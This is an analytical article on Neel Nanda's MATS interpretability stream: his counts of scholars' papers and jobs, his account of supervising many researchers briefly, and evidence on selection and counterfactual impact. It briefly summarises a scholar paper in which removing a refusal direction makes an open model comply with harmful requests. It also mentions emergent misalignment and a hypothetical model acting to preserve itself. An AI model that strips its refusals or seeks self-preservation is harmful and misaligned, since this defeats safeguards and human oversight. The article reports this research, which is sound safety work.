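# Neel Nanda's count of his MATS scholars' papers and jobs, and whether it shows that one mentor can supervise many researchers well

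## What has Nanda counted, and what do the numbers include?

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He has also mentored about 60 junior researchers through MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, spending roughly an hour and a half a week with each pair. When he advertises for the next group, he reports figures on the papers earlier scholars produced and the jobs they went on to get. In interviews, he explains why so little of his time can be enough. He has not combined the figures and the explanation into a formal argument that one mentor can supervise many researchers well, but readers can easily draw that conclusion. Whether it holds depends first on what the figures count.

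MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, places junior researchers with senior mentors for about three months. It began as SERI MATS, named after a Stanford group concerned with existential risk. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said the founders saw many talented people who wanted to work on AI alignment, and many researchers who would mentor them if someone introduced them. The first mentor, Evan Hubinger, spent his Fridays mentoring seven people. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS offers twelve weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Each mentor runs a stream, a group of scholars who work on that mentor's subject. (Nanda calls participants scholars, although MATS now calls them fellows.) The programme also employs research managers, who, according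 to MATS's *Winter 2026*, meet most scholars and mentors every week to help with planning and stuck projects.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Training sets the network's numbers, and the researcher tries to work out what procedure they carry out. Nanda's best-known example is a tiny network that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, much as a clock adds hours modulo 12. He found that it treated each number as a rotation around a circle, so combining two rotations gave the sum and passing a full turn automatically handled the wrap-around. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had turned from full reverse-engineering towards solving concrete safety problems. A year later Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift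 at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Nanda's stream has moved the same way, and MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes projects ranging from work deep in a model's internals to reading and editing its written chain of thought.

Nanda rose quickly. He writes in *About Me* that he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, spent a year interning at three AI safety groups and then worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, he said he joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher and took over the team when its lead stepped down a few months later. He was 26 at the time of the interview and has no PhD.

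### From application to paper

The stream runs twice a year. For the round he advertised in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up of what they learned. He offered about 32 applicants a place in the five-week online exploration phase. The first three weeks are part-time preparation, with talks, reading and projects that last a few days. In the last two weeks, participants work full time in pairs on a research sprint.

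About eight people, chosen largely through the sprint, enter the research phase, which lasts twelve weeks in person and in which each pair writes a paper. Many then take an optional extension of three to twelve months to finish that paper and sometimes publish a second. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants, according to its *Summer 2026*. The stages and their sizes have stayed much the same, and Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, again announced about 32 places in the first stage and about eight in the next.

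Some of the two dozen or so who stop after the exploration phase stay in MATS. In the summer 2025 cohort, MATS 8.0, five of them found other mentors through taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers from their sprint projects. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now mentors in MATS, also offers interviews to sprint participants whom Nanda does not take on, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

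### The count and its versions

Nanda gave the fullest count in the same August 2025 advertisement. He wrote that in three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 top conference papers. A top conference here means NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading peer-reviewed venues in machine learning. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Two more led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

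This was a recruiting post. Nanda wanted strong candidates to spend a couple of working days applying, and he chose his figures and examples accordingly. He was candid in other respects, listing reasons not to apply and calling his own assessment of applicants very noisy, but the totals are his own and he chose what to count.

| When | Where | People | Papers | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Inside View | nine at once | no total | no total |
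| August 2025 | Nanda's recruiting post | 50 in three years | 30+ from MATS; 15 at top conferences | seven in interpretability at frontier labs; two team leads at the UK institute |
| September 2025 | 80,000 Hours | about 50 in four years | no total | seven at frontier AI companies; "several" in government or regulatory roles |
| 2026 | MATS | about 60 worked with; about 50 alumni | no total | no total |

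Three years is the correct figure for August 2025. In mid-2023 Nanda said he had been mentoring for nearly a year, so he started in the second half of 2022. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave the figure of four years, probably because Nanda had been in the field that long.

The two figures on the 2026 page, 50 and "about 60" people, are harder to reconcile. They could both be right if about ten people were still in the programme when MATS wrote the page, but the 50 may equally be left over from the year before. Two more rounds of eight would have brought the total to about 66 by the end of summer 2026, so "about 60" is either imprecise or slightly out of date. Neither that page nor Ha's notice updates the number of papers or jobs. Dividing the 2025 papers by the 2026 number of people would understate the rate, so the calculations below use the August 2025 figures throughout.

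### Who the fifty are

Nanda does not define the 50, but they are almost certainly the people who reached the research phase, excluding the larger number who took part only in the exploration phase. In a footnote to the post, he breaks down his four most recent cohorts by background, including nine machine learning PhD students or recent graduates, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and one neuroscience postdoc. The list adds up to 33 people, or about eight per cohort, which matches the size of the research phase. That leaves 17 for the earlier cohorts, enough for two groups of the size he had in 2023. If the 50 included everyone in the exploration phase, a single phase of 32 would account for most of the total.

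### Papers per person

By those figures, Nanda's scholars averaged 0.6 papers and 0.3 top-conference papers each. MATS as a whole has a lower ratio of papers to researchers. In August 2026 it counted more than 630 researchers and over 215 papers, or about 0.34 papers per person, but its streams include policy and governance, where researchers don't usually produce conference papers.

Dividing the number of papers by the number of scholars understates how much each scholar published. Machine learning papers often have many authors, and the first author gets most of the credit. Nanda's scholars work in pairs and share first authorship, so 15 top-conference papers can give up to 30 people a first authorship, which would be 60% of the 50 scholars. The 30 MATS papers could supply 60 first authorships, more than one for each scholar. These figures are upper limits, because some scholars published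 twice and a paper may have only one first author.

Nanda is less clear about how many scholars published a co-first-author paper at a top venue, which he describes in three ways in the same post. In the summary, "the typical scholar" publishes at least one. Later in the post, all recent scholars have done so, and in a footnote "almost all" have. The footnote is the safest of the three, but even that is hard to reconcile with the total of 15 papers. Of the 33 people in the last four cohorts, eight were only halfway through the programme. For the other 25 to have one first authorship each, with two to a paper, at least 13 of the 15 papers would have to be theirs, and hardly anyone could have a second. That would leave at most two papers for the first 17 scholars. This is possible, but the claim is easier to reconcile with the total if "recent" means two cohorts rather than three.

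On the other hand, the figure of 0.3 was bound to rise. Nanda notes that many of the 30 papers were too new to have been through peer review, so the 15 that had not appeared at a top conference had not all been rejected. He does not say how many were still awaiting review.

The 30 papers may also include some by exploration-phase participants, who are not among the 50 people counted. Nanda helped eight to ten of these participants in summer 2025. If they wrote in the pairs they had formed for the sprint, they produced four or five papers. Removing five papers from the 30 would lower the rate from 0.6 to 0.5 papers per person. Earlier cohorts may have added more such papers.

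### Jobs

Seven people out of 50 is 14%, and adding the two team leads in London brings the share to 18%. Nanda wrote that the seven do interpretability research at frontier labs. Wiblin's descriptions are broader. On the podcast he said they were doing important work at frontier AI companies, and in the written summary of the episode he said only that they work at "major AI companies". Nanda's description omits anybody who went to a frontier lab to do other work, so 14% is best read as a minimum for employment at such companies. At least one of the seven, Conmy, works for Nanda.

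The total of 50 also includes people who were not yet looking for work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had about 16 scholars at the time, twice as many as he intended, because he is not good at getting people to move on. If all 16 are among the 50 and none was among the seven, the share among scholars who had finished is seven in 34, or about 21%.

### A check against the public record

The author database csauthors lists at least 68 papers under Neel Nanda's name between 2021 and 2025. That total is consistent with more than 30 MATS papers but can't confirm them, because it includes preprints and all his other work, some of it from before he mentored anyone. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, also includes work he did without MATS scholars, such as a 2023 workshop paper with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg on a network that plays the board game Othello. Checking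 the count would require matching each paper's authors against the list of scholars in each cohort. The csauthors record does suggest that the August 2025 figure soon went out of date, since it lists at least six preprints from October 2025 alone.

### The papers he highlights

The post links to a list of the papers and highlights a few. In one, scholars showed that an openly available language model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a particular direction in its internal activity, and that removing this direction with simple linear algebra makes the model comply. Nanda says the result prompted projects at several frontier labs, including a Meta paper on fixing the weakness.

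Another was the first paper on transcoders. A transcoder replaces one layer of a network and is built so that only a few of its parts are active at a time and a person has some chance of understanding them. Anthropic published its better-known papers on the technique nine months later.

A third paper was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR. It used sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into separately readable pieces, to show that models can internally represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing. This finding bears on why models make facts up. Nanda has since become less enthusiastic about the tool, and he warned the 2025 applicants that it is easy to waste effort on it when a simpler method would work as well or better.

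Other researchers have disputed one of the earliest papers from his stream, which he did not single out. Bilal Chughtai, working with Nanda and Lawrence Chan, argued that small networks learn to combine permutations using an algorithm from representation theory, the branch of mathematics that turns such operations into matrices. Chughtai presented the work at ICML in 2023, so it is probably one of the 15. A rebuttal was out by that summer. Nanda told The Inside View that he had not yet read the rebuttal, but that it was apparently fairly compelling and the original paper might have misidentified the algorithm. He still stood by the paper's other finding, that networks with different random starting points do not all learn the same solution.

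## How can one person supervise eight or sixteen researchers?

Nanda says scholars need a mentor for the parts of research that take the least time. He explained this to 80,000 Hours in September 2025 and, more briefly, in his recruiting post the month before. Coding fills most of a researcher's hours, but beginners improve quickly because they soon see whether a program works. Choosing what to work on takes very little time but is slow to learn, because a researcher may wait months to find out whether a choice was good. A mentor who already has that judgement can apply it in a short meeting and leave the time-consuming work to the scholars.

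### Lending research taste

Nanda calls this judgement research taste. He says it covers decisions within a project, such as which direction looks most promising and which experiment would test a hypothesis without being too hard to run, though people often think it means only choosing the project. By his estimates, researchers wait longer for feedback on larger decisions.

| What the researcher does | Time until they can tell whether it went well |
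|---|---|
| Write code | minutes or hours |
| Understand a concept | hours |
| Design an experiment | days to weeks |
| Choose a direction within a project | weeks, perhaps months |
| Choose a project | months |

Nanda compares a new researcher to a neural network in training, whose intuitions improve with plenty of good data. Someone who needs months to judge one project gets only a few examples a year. He advises beginners to learn the skills that are quicker to learn first and rely on a mentor's taste in the meantime. If they can't find a mentor, he suggests trying unambitious projects they won't mind abandoning.

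By the same logic, a large stream also improves the mentor's taste. With four pairs, Nanda sees four projects succeed or fail in the time a lone researcher might finish one. But slow feedback makes it hard for scholars to check his advice. A pair that follows a bad suggestion about what to study may not find out until the programme is nearly over, so the argument works only if the mentor's taste is good.

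In the recruiting post, Nanda lists what he contributes. He helps scholars choose a problem, decide between directions and recognise a dead end. He also helps them design clean experiments, thinks of other explanations for their results, judges whether the evidence is strong enough and points them to papers they may have missed. He adds that some scholars benefit from a light-touch manager who encourages them and holds them to account.

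When describing the stages of research to 80,000 Hours, he gave an example that suggests how quickly a mentor can give such help. Suppose a language model acts as if it wants to preserve itself. It may simply be confused, and a researcher could test this by changing the part of the prompt that might be confusing it. A mentor can suggest both the explanation and the test in a couple of minutes. The pair might then need days to write the new prompts, run them and interpret the results.

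### The weekly arithmetic

With four pairs, Nanda's check-ins take six hours a week, which he says he can fit into one evening. That is 45 minutes per scholar if divided equally, although both partners attend the full 90 minutes. Each pair gets 18 hours over the 12-week research phase. MATS expects scholars to work 40 hours a week, so a pair works about 960 hours in that time, and Nanda's meetings equal just under 2% of that.

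Each pair also works for about 80 hours between meetings. Nanda recommends that researchers ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and consider changing tools if they have not. He meets his scholars only once a week, so they have to notice for themselves when they are stuck.

The six hours a week cover only one cohort. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that having 16 scholars at once was "kind of an issue". Meeting eight pairs for the full hour and a half would take 12 hours a week, although MATS mentors generally meet scholars less often during the extension. If eight people arrive every six months and 16 are usually present, the average stay is a year. The research phase takes up less than a quarter of that, so many papers probably received more than 18 hours of his time.

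The exploration phase adds to Nanda's workload. He scheduled one research phase from 5 January to 27 March 2026, and Ha announced the next round's exploration phase for 2 February to 6 March. For those five weeks he was due to run both phases at once, as well as supervise anyone on an extension. He also has to read applications, judge the sprint projects and comment on drafts. The evening a week covers only the check-ins, so the whole stream takes more of his time than that.

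### What has to be true of the scholars

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he tries to select people who already work fairly well alone and have decent research judgement. The exploration phase lets him check this before he commits to them. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a review by programme staff Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that for that cohort he accepted 30 people into the exploration phase and ten of them into the next. Successful pairs continued their sprint projects, so they began the research phase with a partner, a problem and some early results. This makes 18 hours of supervision more plausible, but strong selection could also explain much of the scholars' later success.

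The exploration phase offers little individual supervision. In winter 2023–24, participants could watch Nanda do research live, attend his lectures, join reading groups and program together. He warns applicants that he is one person with more than 30 participants, so they must direct their own work. He also warns that some find the competition for places very stressful. Scholars who get through have told him that he is good at generating ideas and finding flaws in their reasoning, but that he can be blunt and expects independence.

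He also often doesn't read his scholars' code, and told 80,000 Hours that he just hopes it isn't full of bugs. This is a weak point in the argument, because a mentor uses taste to judge the results the code produces. An experienced researcher may notice an odd result, but could go through every check-in without noticing a bug that produces a believable number.

AI coding tools may make this worse. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. He reported that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically, while experienced ones recognise bad design and correct it. Nanda encourages applicants to use AI for coding and holds them responsible for the quality. As AI takes over more of the coding, taste becomes a larger share of what a person contributes, which strengthens his case for lending scholars his own. But someone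 still has to check the code, and in his stream the scholars do most of that.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, partly because they have no time for their students, and he advised applicants to ask those students how much time they get. His own stream carries the same risk, but he states the length of the weekly meeting in the advertisement, so applicants know what to expect.

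### The other people who help

Nanda's scholars also get help from other people. Each has a partner working full time on the same paper, who can check code and argue about results when Nanda is absent. Other researchers may join as co-authors, as Lawrence Chan did on Chughtai's permutation paper. Joint supervision is routine elsewhere in MATS. In one large stream with mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations, each project has a primary mentor, and some also have co-mentors, who may be just as involved.

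Research managers take on another part of the job. MATS had offered scholars optional coaching, which it kept confidential from their mentors. In autumn 2023 it instead tried having a staff member meet weekly with each scholar of another mentor, Ethan Perez. The staff member asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins. MATS extended the system to most of the programme that winter.

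In a survey by Rocket and colleagues, the median scholar said research managers gave them ten extra productive hours over the ten-week phase, and the median mentor reported gaining four. 57% of mentors said they would "probably not" have given scholars this extra time themselves, so research managers supplied some supervision that scholars would otherwise have gone without. Rocket and colleagues also expected research managers to let each mentor take more scholars once funding allowed larger streams.

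### What scholars said about their mentors

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, a staff review by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, covered the previous cohort. Some of the two reviews' questions differed, but both include figures on mentorship and staff support across MATS.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars in the research phase | 60 | 63 |
| Average rating of mentors | 8.0 out of 10 | 8.1 out of 10 |
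| Importance of mentorship | 61% said at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor | 38% of 61 respondents called it the most valuable element |
| Mentor's time per week | often 1–2 hours, according to staff | median 2.0 hours and mean 3.0, according to scholars |
| Met support staff at least once | 49 of 60 | 92% of 56 respondents |

Nanda's hour and a half is close to these figures, though the winter median covers all communication with a mentor and his figure covers only the scheduled meeting. Alex Turner, who runs another MATS stream, meets each scholar alone for about 45 minutes a week and also has a weekly team lunch. About half of the summer 2023 scholars said their mentor discussed projects only at a high level, so it isn't unusual for a mentor to stay out of the details. Nanda stands out more for how many pairs he supervises at once than for how much time he gives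 each pair.

Scholars across MATS generally rated their mentors highly, but the ratings average together streams of very different sizes, so they don't show how satisfaction changes as a mentor takes on more people. Scholars may also have rated generously, since mentors' endorsements helped decide who got an extension.

Their comments give some support to both sides. One summer scholar attributed more than 90% of the programme's effect to time with the mentor, who had noticed slight misconceptions in the scholar's thinking. This is the kind of quick correction Nanda describes. But a winter scholar whose meetings had shrunk to 20 or 30 minutes a week spent them mostly giving updates and got almost no help with the project between meetings. Nanda's meetings are at least three times as long, but these comments suggest that a mentor can offer little help below some minimum amount of time.

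Nanda also hopes that scholars who rely on his research taste will develop their own. In winter 2023–24, scholars across MATS rated their research taste 1.35 points higher on a ten-point scale at the end of the programme than at the start. Their ratings rose by 1.53 points for technical skills and 1.93 for knowledge of the field. Taste had the smallest rise, which fits Nanda's claim that it is the slowest to learn, but the differences are small and the scholars rated themselves.

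### Are large streams a good use of a mentor?

Nanda's stream is large by MATS standards. In winter 2023–24 he had ten of the programme's 63 scholars (16%), although MATS had at least 20 mentors. According to MATS's account of how it selects mentors, the median scholar shared a mentor with one other scholar in summer 2024 and with two others in winter 2024–25. These figures count co-mentors as one mentor, so they overstate how many scholars some individuals supervised.

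Limited funding kept some streams small, but most mentors didn't want eight scholars. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 scholars, or about 2.6 each. In the survey a year earlier, 95% of mentors said that another scholar would slow their own projects. Nanda gives up research time too, but he told 80,000 Hours that he finds supervising fun and can have much more impact by improving 10 to 20 other researchers. A mentor who reluctantly took on eight scholars might get worse results from the same timetable.

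The case for large streams is strongest if good mentors are the scarce resource. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote in a 2026 online discussion that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reached a similar conclusion from about three years of published reports and posts on hiring. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026 and found a shortage of senior researchers to guide them.

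Under those conditions, a mentor can do more good in total while giving each scholar less. If a mentor moves from three scholars to eight, the total benefit rises as long as each of the eight gets more than 37.5% of what each of the three would have got. If Nanda is right that most of a mentor's value comes from a few quick judgements, each scholar should get much more than that. The calculation assumes that the five extra scholars would otherwise have had no mentor. If they would have found another good mentor, the gain is smaller and could disappear.

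Teichman reported from his interviews that each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, though he gave no number. He was describing organisations that hire and train permanent staff, who may need more day-to-day management than scholars who have already shown they can work alone. Nanda may therefore be able to supervise more people than a senior researcher on a typical team, but his discomfort with 16 suggests that he had reached his limit or come close.

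The 2024 applications also complicate the claim that mentors are scarce. Prospective mentors asked for 223 scholars when MATS expected to have only 80 places, so plenty of people were willing to supervise. But Kidd's claim is about strong mentors, and MATS generally accepted those its advisers rated at least seven out of ten, plus some with lower ratings to broaden the range of research. Still, because places were limited, each additional scholar for Nanda meant one fewer for another mentor. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off in both retrospectives, noting that a new mentor's first scholar could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

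Large streams may also shift the shortage from mentors to research managers. They depend partly on these managers, whom Żurek found particularly hard to hire. She added that a good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, so MATS can look for them among people who would never become mentors like Nanda. But 40% of the winter 2023–24 mentors who had a research manager thought theirs could use more research experience.

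## How much of the output did the mentoring cause?

Nanda's scholars wrote papers and found jobs, but some would have done so without him. His contribution is the difference between what they achieved and what they would have achieved without him, the latter being what evaluators call the counterfactual. A count of papers doesn't measure the counterfactual.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two mentors each take eight scholars for twelve weeks. The first picks experienced researchers, who write six papers with her but would have written five without her. The second picks newcomers, who write four papers but would have written only one on their own. The first mentor has the longer list, but she added one paper and the second added three. If each spent 72 hours in meetings, as Nanda does with four pairs over a research phase, the first spent 72 hours per added paper and the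 second spent 24. Nanda has published how many papers his scholars wrote, but the case for large streams depends on how many they wrote because of his mentoring.

### Choosing people who can already do the work

Nanda sees each scholar's research twice, in the application task and in the sprint, before he picks about a quarter of those in the exploration phase to continue. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues called that phase indispensable to how he selects scholars. It is a good test because it closely resembles what he later counts. People who do a good interpretability project in a pair in two weeks are more likely than average to write an interpretability paper in a pair in twelve weeks, whoever supervises them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he probably filters for a certain kind of person, and gave this as a reason to be wary of generalising from his advice on research.

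Scholars also learn during the exploration phase, so some of the ability they show in the sprint may come from Nanda. In his August 2025 recruiting post, he wrote that the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But the phase is short and largely self-directed, so scholars probably had most of that ability before it began.

Nanda says that two of his scholars, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, already had several very good interpretability papers when they arrived. Others had been professors. It is hard to tell from such scholars' papers how much a mentor added without knowing how fast they were publishing before.

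Nanda has two replies. His first is that five of his eight scholars in summer 2025 had minimal interpretability experience. Halfway through the programme, some of the five had helped to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write buggy code makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations, and had given MIT Technology Review an interview about it. This is good evidence that he doesn't only select experienced interpretability researchers, but weaker evidence that he made his scholars productive. People new to interpretability can still have plenty of research or programming experience, like the PhD students and software engineers in his recent cohorts.

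Nanda's other reply is that even Conmy and Engels say he added a fair amount of value. Experienced researchers can judge this well because they can compare their work with him to their earlier work. But both now work for him, and he reported their opinion himself, in an advertisement.

MATS (2026) offers a little outside evidence on whom Nanda picks, in a set of web pages dated 10 May that analyse the programme's selection data. The pages name no author, so they are weak evidence on their own. One of them, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, covers 23 people from Nanda's exploration phase who were also in the general applicant pool for summer 2026. MATS had scored applicants on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and 14 of the 23 fell below the score needed to reach mentors. Even so, mentors ranked 13 of the 23 (57%), including eight of those 14, as people they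 might take. The figure for all empirical-research applicants who reached that stage was only 19%.

The 57% may include Nanda's own choices. If all eight places in his research phase went to people among the 13, other mentors ranked five of the remaining 15. That is a third, which is higher than 19%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The firmer finding is that Nanda's judgement and MATS's score often disagreed. He says he wants the most promising people rather than those who look best on paper, and these figures suggest he does choose that way. This makes selection harder to correct for, because an evaluator could match his scholars with other applicants who had similar CVs but would miss whatever he saw in the sprint.

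### Scholars who joined his own team

Conmy leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind, and Engels works there too. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Engels was doing a PhD in interpretability and that he persuaded Engels to leave it a few years early, already convinced he was excellent. Conmy is one of the seven former scholars Nanda counts at frontier labs. If Engels is another, only five got their jobs from somebody other than their mentor, which is 10% of the 50 instead of 14%.

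These hires are still some evidence that both men are good researchers, since Nanda had watched them work and his team suffers if he hires badly. But his decision to hire them isn't an independent judgment of his mentoring. He also clearly caused Engels's change of job, but as an employer, by offering a post to someone whose research he admired.

Joseph Bloom, by contrast, went elsewhere. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Nanda mentored him in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and he now heads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Bloom calls MATS the best way to build skills and a network quickly, but he is praising the whole programme. He has also maintained TransformerLens and written SAE Lens, two software packages for interpretability research, and that work could have brought him to an employer's attention even without a mentor.

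### What alumni think would have happened

The usual way to estimate a counterfactual in this field is to ask participants. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Some said the programme brought publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

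The 78% is less impressive than it looks because it combines people who were fairly sure with people who were only allowing for the possibility, and alumni who had got a lot out of MATS were probably more likely to reply. The most common kind of publication counted was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, so the figure can't be applied directly to Nanda's conference papers.

The survey, too, was about MATS as a whole. In it, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, but 82% said the same of their peers. Alumni generally got less from mentors who had very little time or less mentoring experience. Nanda has a lot of experience but not much time for each scholar, so this finding doesn't clearly count for or against him.

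Thirty percent of the alumni would have come without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an impact evaluator, argued in 2026 that people this motivated are the most likely to have got into alignment research anyway. That is plausible, but they may also have been willing to work unpaid because they saw no other way to get a mentor.

Scholars' plans before the programme somewhat support that second reading. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket and colleagues asked the cohort what they would most likely be doing if MATS didn't exist. The answers included independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%), and alignment research with a mentor (13%). So up to 37% expected to be doing this kind of research anyway, but few expected to have a mentor. Hindsight couldn't affect these answers, as it could in the alumni survey.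 But they cover only one winter, and some of these scholars might have found a mentor by the next.

A later survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. MATS received 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025, and the unsigned analysis uses 106 of them. Respondents could name more than one kind of help.

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
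| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

In the survey of MATS alumni, skill comes first, as Nanda's account of mentoring would predict, but a CV and a reference are close behind. A mentor can write a reference quickly, so even a busy one can provide them for many people. A reference helps employers recognise ability sooner, which benefits both sides, but it doesn't make the scholar better at research. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that it over-represents successful and engaged alumni.

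MATS's more recent programme-wide figures don't include any estimate of the counterfactual.

| When MATS reported | Whom the figure covers | Share working in the field | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72 survey respondents | 78% | 68% had published |
| Spring 2026 | alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% | more than 200 in total |
| Autumn 2026 | alumni from before 2026 | 75% | more than 215 in total |

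In spring MATS counted 527 alumni, and by autumn it was reporting more than 17,000 citations. The fall from 80% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that newer alumni are doing worse, because the later figure includes people who had less time to find a job. MATS gives no method or response rate for either 2026 percentage. Both show that most alumni stay in the field, but they would be just as high if MATS had picked people who were going to stay anyway.

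### Comparing Nanda's stream with the rest of MATS

Nanda's scholars can also be compared with other MATS scholars, who get the same housing, stipend and staff support, so any difference in results might be due to the mentor. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another page of the unsigned analysis, gives publication rates by cohort. It counts each person in their last cohort, which separates those who stayed for an extension from those who did not.

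| Main programme | Published, no extension | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Only 12 of the 87 scholars from winter 2026 had published something, but they had barely had time to. Across the four earlier rounds, 59% of scholars without an extension published something, compared with 75% of those with one. Many of Nanda's scholars take an extension, so 75% is the fairer benchmark for them. He claims that almost all his recent scholars have a co-first-author paper at a top conference. If so, his stream is well above that benchmark, even though his measure is stricter than MATS's, which counts any publication it has tracked.

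The extension figures show why such a gap is hard to interpret. Scholars on an extension had several more months to write, which surely helped. But they had also chosen to continue and MATS had approved them, so they may have had the most promising projects. The same two explanations apply to Nanda's scholars, who get his advice but were also selected through a sprint that other streams don't run.

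Applicants' records predict publication somewhat. The analysis built models to predict which scholars would publish and measured their accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen scholar who published higher than one who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 in the four cohorts tested. For the two latest, the best single predictor was the applicant's previous publications. These results are probably too high, because the cohorts were small and the analysis tested each model on the same people used to build it. The summer 2025 estimate rests on 21 people and could plausibly be from 0.56 to 0.97.

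In three cohorts, application features explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their scholars. Mentoring could account for much of the rest, but these figures don't show that it does, because the rest also includes luck, the choice of project, inconsistent rating and ability that an application doesn't reveal. Nanda's sprint is designed to find that kind of ability.

His stream also differs in subject from those on policy and governance, where conference papers are less common. A fair comparison would need other interpretability streams whose scholars had similar ability and as much time. MATS left Nanda out of its stream-by-stream analyses because he runs a separate selection process. Even if his scholars did better in a fair comparison, the cause could be another part of the stream, such as the five extra weeks of preparation or a well-matched partner, rather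 than the weekly hour and a half of mentoring.

### The applicants who just missed

Thomas-Walters's remark about unpaid scholars comes from an audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS. None had published any comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She counted MATS among the most transparent. Ryan Kidd, the MATS co-director, replied that Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker in the field, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The funder may therefore know more than the public, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

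Thomas-Walters proposed estimating the programmes' effect from records they already have. They score applicants and accept those above some cut-off. Because scores are imprecise, applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly equal in ability, but only those above it take part. If the two groups' later careers differ sharply at the cut-off, the programme is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. She suggested checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Evaluators could find much of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings without a survey.

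The method needs rejected applicants who are good enough to compare, and MATS appears to have them. Kidd wrote in an earlier comment that many of the people it turns down are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience, who can't find better options.

Nanda's stream is too small for this comparison, though. Suppose the four people just above his cut-off and the four just below it are similar enough to compare, and that, to use invented rates, three quarters of the first group and half of the second go on to publish at a top conference. In one round that is three people against two, which could easily be chance. An evaluator would need about 55 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual level of statistical significance, which would take seven years at two rounds a year. The eight people are also not independent cases,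 because Nanda judges sprint projects done in pairs.

In summer 2025, at least a third of the roughly 24 people who missed the cut for the research phase still wrote papers with Nanda's help. This is the closest thing to a comparison group that he has published. People who reach the exploration phase may be good enough to write papers without the full programme, or even a small amount of his help may help a lot. Either way, a near-miss study of his stream would measure the effect of the research phase but not the effect of his help outside it.

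Thomas-Walters recommended pooling several programmes to address the problem of size. Pooling could show whether fellowships work in general, but not whether any one programme does, let alone any one mentor.

Kidd objected that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. A yes-or-no count would miss the gain to a scholar who publishes a year early. Thomas-Walters answered that this made the study easier, because an evaluator can compare how long each group took to find a first job. For Nanda's stream, the dates of papers and jobs could be as informative as the totals.

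Some of Kidd's other objections were to a different proposal, a commenter's suggestion that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd said that mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and that MATS can't make them work with anyone else. He added that its most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, take six to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait when advanced AI may be only a few years off. These are serious obstacles to a random draw, but they matter much less for a study of past applicants. Such a study wouldn't change who works with whom, and the 18 months have already passed for the cohorts up to 2024.

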